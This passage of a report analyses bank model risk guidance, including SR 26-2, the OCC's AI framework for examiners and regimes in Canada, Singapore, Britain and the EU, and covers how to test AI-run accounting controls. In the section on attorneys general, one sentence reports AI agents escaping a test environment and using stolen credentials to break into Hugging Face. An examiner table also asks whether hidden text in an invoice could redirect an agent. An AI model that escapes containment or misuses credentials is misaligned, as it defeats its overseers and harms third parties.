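| Use before validation | Acceptable if, for example, data were too scarce, with compensating controls | Acceptable for reasons such as "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
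| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model; their pay could depend on the quality of their reviews | Reviewers need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion of assets at the FDIC | "Most relevant" above $30 billion |
| Departing from the guidance | Non-binding in law, but written in terms of "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

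The narrower definition of a model takes many small tools out of scope. At the example bank, the credit score is still a model, but a spreadsheet that multiplies account balances by a fixed fee is not, and neither is the software that blocks payments without a purchase order. The definition fits poorly with judging by consequences because it sorts tools by technique. A wrong formula in a simple spreadsheet that covers $10 billion of deposits could cost more than an error in a complex model that plans branch staffing. The bank has to catch the spreadsheet error through its ordinary controls.

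Model materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose, fits the idea much better. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements count for more. Suppose the credit score decides $5 billion of lending. If it predicts that 2 percent of the loans will default and 3 percent do, the bank has $50 million of defaults it had not priced for, so the score is plainly material. For a model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material, such as a manager deciding to use it to choose who gets a higher credit limit.

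The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and what data are available. For the credit score, the bank might compare new applicants with the training data every month but repeat the full validation only every two years, once there are enough defaults to test it. That could be a better use of time than a full validation every year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the old guidance did not require small community banks to validate models annually, which suggests that some of the uniformity came from how people read SR 11-7 and not from its wording.

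SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7 about using a model before it is validated. Under SR 11-7, the main justification was that the bank could not yet do the validation because a new product had too little data. Under SR 26-2, an urgent need also counts. The agencies expect the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider limits on its use. The example bank might cap a new score at $5,000 a loan and $50 million in total until the validators finish. But the agencies don't define an urgent need, and the managers most likely to claim one are those whose sales depend on the launch.

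On independence, the agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises the function. A colleague from the developers' own department could validate the credit score, provided they were expert and objective. The agencies still warn about conflicting incentives between model developers and validators, but they have dropped most of their guidance on dealing with the conflict, such as advice on how to pay validators.

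The $30 billion figure is a guide, so a smaller bank may still come within SR 26-2 if it has many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking. Under an OCC regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, numerical thresholds in guidance are examples and do not imply requirements. Sullivan & Cromwell link the figure to the OCC's classification of banks below $30 billion as community banks. The example bank, with $80 billion, is well above that figure.

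The promise of no supervisory criticism is a smaller change than it sounds, because the same regulation already barred OCC examiners from criticising a bank for failing to comply with guidance. They can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner may not criticise the example bank for breaching SR 26-2 by skipping a validation, but may criticise it for the unsafe practice of lending $5 billion based on an untested score.

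How often that happens depends on what counts as unsafe. The OCC and the FDIC have since issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on matters requiring attention, which are formal findings that examiners tell a bank to fix. In Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, Comptroller Jonathan Gould describes the change as a return to "risk-based supervision".

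The agencies' October 2025 test, whether a practice is likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition, can be less strict than an auditor's. In the earlier example, the invoice agent wrongly booked $48 million of software as expenses, above the auditor's $40 million materiality threshold. If the bank has $8 billion of capital, the error equals 0.6 percent of it, and it moves costs between years without losing any cash. The auditor might well report a material weakness where the examiner has no formal finding to make.

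### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 mentions generative and agentic AI only in a footnote, where the agencies exclude these models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. For any tool the guidance does not cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

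At the example bank, SR 26-2 covers the credit score, so the bank should validate it, monitor it and have qualified people challenge it. SR 26-2 excludes the invoice agent, both because it runs on a generative model and because it acts on other systems by itself. The bank still has to control the agent under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, manage the supplier under separate guidance on third parties, and operate safely and soundly. SR 26-2 does not call for the bank to add the agent to its model inventory or have independent staff test it before launch, though the bank may choose to do both.

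A single process can include both covered and excluded systems. Suppose the bank starts using a language model to estimate applicants' monthly income from their bank statements, and the estimate feeds into the credit score. The language model is outside the guidance, but SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so validators of the score have to check the income figures wherever they come from. Auditors already trace data from generative AI tools through credit models into the reserves for expected loan losses, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article of June 2026. A language model that feeds a covered model therefore gets some scrutiny under SR 26-2, while an agent that posts to the ledger without involving a covered model gets none, even though a ranking by consequence would probably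 put the agent higher.

Opponents of fixed rules still appear to want detailed guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association doubted that text from a language model was a "quantitative estimate", and wanted the agencies to settle the question and publish AI-specific clarifications. The American Bankers Association asked for guidance that would reflect generative AI and classify the different kinds of AI tool. The agencies answered only the question of scope. BPI and the American Bankers Association have also asked the Commerce Department's standards institute for voluntary guides to securing AI agents, scaled to risk. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, such guides would help a bank identify which automated system is acting, what it may do and what records exist.

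In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to collect comments before deciding whether to write guidance. In early December 2026, more than seven months later, there was no sign that they had issued the request.

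### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on its own on 4 November 2026, when it published Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners listed as the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, and does not mean that the systems outperform people. The OCC prepared the document with help from AI, and a person reviewed and approved it. It mainly covers generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the others.

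The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it only post entries, or also change a supplier's bank details? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What would a month of wrong postings cost? |
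| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Could text hidden in an invoice change what it does? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for its errors, and who sees the error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Could clerks process the invoices if the supplier's service failed? |
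| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the controls still work? |

The framework also has an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Classification may depend on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has given the software) and the degree of human oversight, but not on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists other relevant factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how it affects customers.

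The example bank could use the same language model at very different levels of risk, and its controls should differ accordingly. If the model only suggests a ledger account and a clerk decides, a bad suggestion wastes a minute of the clerk's time. If it posts entries itself above the 0.95 threshold from the earlier example, about 160,000 invoices a year reach the ledger without human review, and some 1,600 of them are wrong. Accountants can reverse a wrong entry once they find it. If the model also pays the invoices, part of the $6.4 million involved leaves the bank, and a fraudster will not return the money.

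Human oversight takes two forms in the framework. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If the bank's agent posts its entries in a batch at midnight and the manager reads a report at nine, the manager has no practical ability to stop the entries and can only correct them. That may be good enough for postings, but it is hardly enough for payments.

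The OCC also offers model risk management, though only as a source of ideas, for the systems that SR 26-2 left out. Some of its principles may be useful for generative AI, and banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model risk work to how fast the system changes and how much its answers vary. Monitoring may cover rare but costly failures as well as average performance, which would address the problem with software invoices that was hidden in the agent's overall error rate of 1 percent.

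However, grading each use separately can miss risks that several uses share. Suppose the bank rents one language model to run its invoice agent, summarise loan files and answer customers. Each use might rank as moderate risk, but a bad update from the supplier would affect all three at once. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider how several models could fail together because they share data or methods. The OCC's framework lists interdependencies as one factor in classifying a use, but does not imply that banks must add up AI risk across the whole bank.

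The framework places no formal requirements on banks. The OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and does not want AI treated as a separate category of risk. The practical effect may be greater. Banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), and Morrison Foerster tells clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider. A bank that knows its examiner has a list of sixteen topics will probably prepare for all of them. SR 11-7 came to be treated as a requirement in a similar way. The best protection against this happening again is that examiners are meant to scale their questions to the use, so that a drafting assistant doesn't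 receive the same review as a payment agent.

### Objections and replies

The most common criticism of the April guidance is that the agencies removed one set of expectations for generative AI and put nothing in its place. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that forcing it on them slowed banks down, but objects to the lack of a replacement. Under SR 11-7, every model had an owner and a validator. When several agents work in sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and it is unclear who is accountable for an error that grows along the way. The article's test is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

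The article also relies on a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, and infers that the guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label. That overstates the finding, which concerned a law requiring agencies to send new rules to Congress and did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks.

The June 2026 article in American Banker replies that the footnote does not free banks from scrutiny, because general risk management still applies and examiners will still ask questions. Its stronger argument is that fully validating a supplier's models before launch is "nearly impossible", because the supplier updates them continually and staff find new uses for them. A fixed framework would therefore demand something that banks cannot deliver. The article adds that doing without AI is also risky, since a bank that cannot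 deploy defensive tools until they pass a validation designed for loan-loss models is exposed to attackers who face no such delay.

The point about defensive tools is good and supports an exception for urgent cases. The point about validation is weaker than it seems. The example bank can test its agent before launch on 10,000 old invoices with known answers, but it can't assume that the result still holds after the supplier changes the model or an analyst rewrites the instructions. That is a reason to repeat the test after each change, and an expectation could require this without going out of date. The OCC's November framework answers part of the criticism, since it covers purpose, ownership and testing after changes. But it offers these as considerations for examiners, and only the OCC's examiners use it.

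Another objection is that examiners may be too limited in what they can do when they find a problem. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. AI adds to this concern because an agent can repeat one mistake on every invoice it handles that day. If examiners must wait until a practice looks likely to do material financial harm, they may have little time left to act.

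Supporters reply that a formal finding is a severe measure and that examiners lose sight of serious risks when they issue too many. Schroeder reports that regulators have also been asking banks about their use of advanced models, the limits they set and how they monitor them, which regulators can do without issuing a finding. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The supporters' reply depends on banks acting on informal questions, and because supervision is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how reliably they do.

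In a September 2025 article, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, warned against treating AI as "close enough" to a model, a piece of software or a supplier's service and then forcing it into the rules for one of them. This warning supports the agencies' decision to keep generative AI out of SR 26-2. It also counts against the OCC's reliance on banks' existing risk categories, since AI may not fit them. The OCC's main answer is that it will revise the framework regularly as the technology and its own understanding change.

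The hardest question for this view is whose consequences count. Its supporters trust banks to judge potential harm partly because banks bear the losses from their own mistakes, and in some respects they now bear more of them. The American Banker article on unanswered questions reports that standard insurance clauses have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026, and that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. A bank therefore has good reason to be careful with an agent that pays invoices, but less reason when the losses fall on someone else. If a credit score leads a bank to reject a creditworthy applicant, the bank loses a little interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The OCC's framework includes the effect on customers among its factors, while the test the agencies proposed in October 2025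 considers only the bank's financial condition.

In September 2026, state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The federal agencies had spent the year moving agentic AI out of their guidance, and the attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

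## The view that AI needs explicit rules of its own

Twenty-six attorneys general, from both parties, signed the September 2026 letter to Congress. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they want in any federal scheme:

- federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
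- experienced people making safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development
- no federal override of state law, and power for state officials to enforce the federal rules

Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

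These demands concern the companies that build AI, not the firms that use it. A bank whose AI agent booked $48 million of software to the wrong account would not break any of the proposed rules. The European Union, US state insurance commissioners, and financial regulators in Canada, Singapore and Britain have set written duties for firms that use AI.

### Why general principles may not be enough

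Suppose the example bank never recorded which version of the language model its invoice agent was running in March. An OCC examiner who noticed couldn't cite SR 26-2, which excludes agents, or the OCC's own November framework, which sets no requirements. The examiner would have to show that failing to keep the record was an unsafe practice. The bank would reply that March's postings were fine, and the missing record could have helped check that claim. If a rule required a version number for every model, the examiner would only have to show that the number was missing from the inventory.

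The best argument for explicit rules is that general principles let the firm that pays for a control decide how much of it is enough, and an outsider who disagrees has to prove the harm. Under a written duty, an examiner has to show only that the firm didn't comply, and can do so before anything has gone wrong. The argument is stronger where the harm falls on customers, because the firm may never notice it.

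SR 11-7 gives this view some support, because its detailed text changed what banks did. But it was never binding, which suggests that legal force may matter less than supporters of binding rules suppose.

A regulator can write rules that require a list of models, a named owner and a new test after each change. Writing a rule for how accurate an invoice agent must be is much harder, because a 1 percent error rate that is harmless on stationery is material on software contracts. All five regimes below leave that judgment largely to the firm.

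### Who the five regimes cover, and what a breach costs

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and many of its insurers, rewrote its model risk rules in *Guideline E-23*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026 (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published its model risk principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is a statute covering many industries. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in the United States adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that each state can issue as its own.

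| Regime | Firms it covers | Start | Generative AI and agents | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers, including foreign branches | 1 May 2027 | Yes in effect: OSFI includes AI and autonomous models without naming either type | No stated penalty; OSFI has its general supervisory powers |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | All financial institutions | 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk systems; 7 October 2028 for the rest | Yes, both | No fine; a worse supervisory assessment |
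| UK, SS1/23 | Banks and other firms with approval to set capital using their own models | 17 May 2024 | Yes, where the system fits the PRA's definition of a model | No fine for departing from the statement itself; the PRA can enforce its underlying rules |
| EU AI Act, credit and insurance duties | Developers and users of AI that scores individuals' credit or prices their life or health insurance | Originally 2 August 2026; negotiators agreed in May 2026 on 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the system has one of those uses | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
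| US insurance bulletin | Insurers in the states that have issued it, roughly half | State by state since December 2023 | Generative AI by name; agents through a broad definition of AI | Action under existing insurance law |

Only the EU regime is a law with its own fines. OSFI calls E-23 "principles-based", and MAS describes its guidelines in similar terms. The difference from the US banking approach is therefore smaller than the word "rules" implies. These regulators state explicitly that AI is in scope and which steps they expect, but most still rely on ordinary supervision to make firms comply.

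### Canada's duties for models

OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to "generate results". SR 26-2 covers only complex methods that produce quantitative estimates. The invoice agent's ledger postings are results but hardly estimates, so the agent fits the Canadian definition far better than the American one. Firms told OSFI during its consultation that the definition was too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad and relies on risk ratings to keep the work proportionate to the risk.

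OSFI expects an institution to look for models across the whole enterprise, including those it buys, and to record each model's identifier, name and description, risk rating, owner, developer and origin. Models with more than negligible risk go into a formal inventory with eleven further entries, including the version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. The entry for dependencies may be the most useful for AI. If the entries for the example bank's agent, loan summaries and customer service all list the same supplier's model, a reader can see a shared risk that grading each use separately can miss.

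The risk rating is based on the model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before controls. It reflects the size of the portfolio, the effect on customers and the model's autonomy. So the bank could not justify a low rating for its agent by arguing that a monthly budget comparison would catch the errors. It could probably lower the rating by making the agent less autonomous, for instance by having a clerk approve each posting, though OSFI doesn't specify how to distinguish a limit on autonomy from a control.

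The rating determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine a model. Reviewers must be independent of the model's development. They should review a model when it is new or modified, when its performance breaches a threshold, when its data changes significantly, and on scheduled dates. Between reviews, the bank monitors performance against its own thresholds, tracks outside changes such as new versions, and keeps a plan in case the model fails or becomes unavailable. Senior management reports model risk to the board. OSFI also treats the inventory as a basis for regulatory reporting, but E-23 sets no deadline for reporting a model failure to OSFI.

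OSFI's E-23 sets no minimum accuracy, no sample size and no fixed interval between reviews. An institution can also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures or if the people involved justify the use. The justification requirement is loose enough that a sales department that wants to use a model could probably meet it.

### Singapore's duties for all AI

MAS's guidelines apply to AI directly, so a firm doesn't first have to decide whether a chatbot or an agent counts as a model. They cover both generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The board and senior management have to set the appetite for AI risk and make clear who is accountable. Institutions also have to manage AI risk throughout a system's life, and they remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third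 party developed or operates it, as CNA reported in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

In its draft guidelines of November 2025, MAS proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, according to Fintech News Singapore. The law firm Rahmat Lim lists testing, monitoring, human oversight and change management among the proposed controls in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Linklaters, another law firm, judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, but still expected "major compliance uplift exercises".

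Expectations for AI agents are the least settled. The general expectations apply to them, but MAS will consult in 2027 on what else firms need for agents. Meanwhile, MAS and the industry have been developing a framework of safeguards for agents, which Lim described in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026).

### Britain, the EU and the US insurance commissioners

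SS1/23 looks much like SR 11-7, but its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so an agent's choice of ledger account could count. The PRA also expects firms to consider applying relevant parts of their model risk practices to complex rule-based software that materially affects business decisions, a category that SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. Firms keep an inventory of models, sort them into tiers, have independent staff validate them and make a senior manager responsible overall. The audit committee should have a report at least once a year on how effective model risk management is for financial reporting. The PRA wants this partly so that external auditors can plan their work around it.

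The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use. High-risk uses include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not motor or home insurance. The developer must run a risk management process, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, assess its conformity before launch and register it in an EU database. A company that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. If the system is used for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, the company must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result. Developers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Banks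 can meet some of these duties through the internal governance rules that already bind them.

The US insurance bulletin has the lightest procedural requirements of the five. Each insurer should have a written programme for AI that covers governance, risk controls, internal audit and suppliers, in proportion to the harm its systems could do to consumers. The commissioners encourage testing for errors and unfair discrimination but set no method or interval. Insurers make no routine filings, but a commissioner who opens an investigation can ask for the programme, the inventory of AI systems and the validation records. The bulletin creates no new offence, and one is hardly necessary for pricing because state laws already prohibit unfairly discriminatory rates, however the insurer arrived at them.

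### The bank's two systems under Canadian and EU rules

Suppose the example bank has a branch in Toronto that uses both of its AI systems. The credit score counts as a model in both countries, so the developers' tests and much of the validators' work would serve both supervisors. In Canada, though, the bank would find it harder to defend using a validator from the developers' own department, because OSFI expects the review process to be independent of development. The ratings may also differ, because US materiality rests on exposure and purpose, while OSFI counts customer impacts as well. A $50 million loan programme is small beside the bank's $80 billion of assets, but it could be rated higher in Toronto if it determines who gets a mortgage.

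The gap is much larger for the invoice agent, which SR 26-2 leaves out. In Canada it would probably need all seventeen inventory entries and a rating that reflects its ability to post without approval. Changes then trigger reviews, so the agent could need 16 a year if the supplier releases four versions and the bank's staff revise its instructions every month. At three weeks each, the reviews would take 48 weeks, about one validator's working year. Most could be far shorter, since the bank could rerun its test on old invoices, which E-23 would make hard to skip.

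Suppose the bank also opens a consumer lending business in Germany and uses the same score there. Because it both built and uses the score, it has the duties of developer and user. It must finish the conformity assessment and the rights assessment before launch, a requirement with no equivalent in SR 26-2. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played in the decision. This duty is only partly new, since US lenders must already tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. The main difference is the sanction. On revenue of $4 billion, the maximum fine would be $120 million, while a US examiner cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2.

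Almost no AI-specific duties apply to the agent in Germany. Bookkeeping is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's detailed requirements do not cover it, however large the agent's errors are. European legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses to protect people from decisions made about them, so investors in a bank with bad accounts have to rely on accounting and audit law. But if the bank had a language model estimate applicants' incomes and fed the figures into their credit scores, that model would become part of a high-risk system, whatever the bank called it.

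The two explicit regimes treat the agent differently because their legislators or regulators set out to cover different things. A company can't assume that a jurisdiction with strict AI rules also has strict rules for AI in the company's accounts.

### Whether written rules go out of date

The AI Act is the critics' best example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They later postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, largely because the technical standards firms need in order to comply were not ready. A company that had prepared for the original date of August 2026 therefore spent money earlier than it had to.

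Regulators have responded partly by keeping technology out of the wording. E-23 never uses the words "generative" or "agent", yet its provisions on autonomous models, outside version changes and drift fit an invoice agent well. They have also put the detail in documents that are easier to revise. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has defended a principles-based approach because AI keeps evolving, Fintech News Singapore reported. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook written with a consortium of 24 organisations, and Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that it will be updated periodically.

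Both answers have drawbacks. Detail in a handbook is easier to change because it isn't binding, but that brings Singapore close to COSO's position in the United States, which combines broad principles with optional advice. Long transition periods are also a problem. Firms in Singapore have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on life cycle controls, and the example bank's agent might run on eight different versions of its supplier's model before then. The duties most likely to remain useful through those changes are simple ones, such as recording the model version and testing again after it changes.

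### Whether conflicting regimes overload international banks

In its January 2026 reply to MAS's consultation, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for financial firms in the region, said the draft was too broad and would be disproportionate for low-impact tools (ASIFMA, 2026). *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as "increasingly divergent". The example bank, for instance, would have to treat the same agent as a model in Toronto, as AI in Singapore, and as neither for the purposes of SR 26-2.

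The complaint about low-impact tools is weaker where the regulator lets firms sort their tools first. OSFI allows institutions to exempt models with negligible risk from its full requirements, provided they approve and track each exemption. If 200 of the example bank's 300 models qualify, and recording the basic facts takes 15 minutes a model, the work takes 50 hours. Under the old US practice of annual reviews, the same 200 models would have taken validators 600 weeks. However, cautious staff may rate everything above negligible to avoid an argument with the examiner, much as happened under SR 11-7.

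Overlap between regimes costs money, but none of these five requires a firm to break another. The bank could keep a single inventory with the fields for every country and reuse one set of test results. It can't easily reconcile the classifications, since the same use may be high-risk in Frankfurt because of whom it affects and moderate in New York because it threatens little capital. The practical solution is to apply the stricter duty everywhere, which would extend Canadian expectations well beyond Canada. E-23 already covers models that a Canadian institution takes from foreign offices. If the Toronto branch uses an agent that head office runs in the United States, the bank will probably need a model risk file for it, whatever the US agencies decide about agents.

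## Whether a control run by AI can be tested by sampling

Canada's E-23 calls for a bank to review a model again after a change, and COSO's 2026 guidance calls for a clear reason for any choice of sample. Neither specifies how many of the invoice agent's postings a tester should check or what a clean result would prove. With ordinary software, auditors have often been able to test a control once and rely on the result for years.

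### Why one test of ordinary software can last for years

The example bank's payment system blocks any payment that matches no purchase order. If an auditor enters one payment with an order and one without, and the system handles both correctly, it should handle the next million the same way, because the program applies the same rule every time. A clerk who got two payments right might still make a mistake on a later one. The software will start to fail only if the program, the data it uses or the computers it runs on change, and general IT controls exist to catch those changes.

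The benchmarking procedure in AS 2201 is based on this reasoning. After a first test sets the baseline, the auditor can skip testing how the control operates in later years if the general IT controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the auditor confirms that the control has not changed since the baseline. The PCAOB considers the strategy safer when the control corresponds to a defined program, when the application changes little, and when the company has a reliable report of when it compiled its programs (turned the source code into working software). A compilation date earlier than the last test is good evidence that nobody has changed the program since that test.

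The PCAOB does not specify when a baseline must be re-established, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate, with an earlier test after any significant change in configuration. A control can also go wrong while its program stays the same. Software that calculates interest gives wrong results if someone alters the rate table it reads, and a control designed for positive amounts stops working once credit notes with negative amounts arrive. The invoice agent depends on such outside settings far more than ordinary software does, because its prompt, thresholds and search sources determine most of its behavior.

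### Why a language model breaks that reasoning

The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor does not let customers alter the source code, because changes are then unlikely. A bank that rents a language model can't alter it either, but the supplier often changes it.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version. Only two published a list showing which version a general product name currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that it serves the same model it evaluated. The study relied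 on public documents and ordinary access, so a bank with a negotiated contract may know more.

Changes to model services can also be measured. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Their statistical test found 37 likely changes on 29 of the services. Most of the services belonged to hosting companies such as Chutes and Nebius, which run other firms' models, so the rate may differ at the large developers. The test also reacts to new hardware or serving software, which may not affect how a model handles an invoice, but a bank that relies on a baseline has to check whether it does.

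The reasoning also breaks down because a model may answer the same request differently on different runs. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it should give the same answer every time. In practice it may not, because the supplier processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can very slightly change the results of the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to one request over 1,000 runs.

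The wording of a prompt can also change a model's output. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies and asked for a neutral score of the evidence, from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). They then told the models to act as a short seller, a risk manager or another kind of investor, and still asked for the neutral score. Across the four roles with the strongest effects, the score moved by 0.20 on average, and by 0.02 to 0.40 depending on the model. About 69 percent of the shift remained when every role read identical passages, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the text. The study did not measure whether the scores became less accurate. For the bank, a harmless-looking sentence about the agent's role could therefore alter postings.

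In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) reworded requests by translating them through several languages and back into English. In both model families they tested, the meaning of the request usually explained a larger share of the variation in answers for larger models than for smaller ones. But the gains were uneven and often modest, and the larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, so a bank can't count on a larger model to ignore wording.

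### How much results vary on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each model 16 times per task at each of two temperatures, 480 runs in all. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5 percent of runs. They conclude that only models with seven or eight billion parameters suit regulated work. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one very large model, and with 16 runs per condition the confidence interval around its 12.5 percent runs from 3.5 to 36 percent. Their strictest measure also treats two summaries with the same figures as different if one comma differs, whereas an accountant cares whether the ledger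 account, amount and period are the same.

Agents repeat their decisions more often than their exact text. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs on 100 invented cases. Half the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. The agent chose one of three responses to each case, such as dismissing or escalating an alert. The share of cases in which every run ended in the same decision ranged from 64 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the task.

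Consistency figures depend on how many times each case is run. An agent that gives its usual answer to a case 90 percent of the time, and one other answer the remaining 10 percent, will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73 percent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but in all eight of eight runs only 43 percent of the time. A bank comparing two suppliers' figures needs to know how many runs each supplier used.

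Newer models still vary between runs. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases. On average, 95 and 94 percent of a case's runs shared its most common decision. Since one differing run out of three lowers a case's agreement by a third, at most about 15 percent of Terra's cases and 17 percent of Sonnet's had any disagreement. But when the comparison included every tool the agent used, with the inputs and results, agreement fell to 52 and 45 percent. In one case, Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs, but in one run it searched past repairs with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two searches found a record of 50 similar cases.

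Some evidence, however, suggests that AI output can be consistent. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three older OpenAI models 50 times on five kinds of finance and accounting task. Sorting texts into two categories was almost perfectly repeatable, and the models were more consistent than expert human annotators. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, reports that average scores on finance questions varied by less than half a percentage point across three runs with random word choice switched on.

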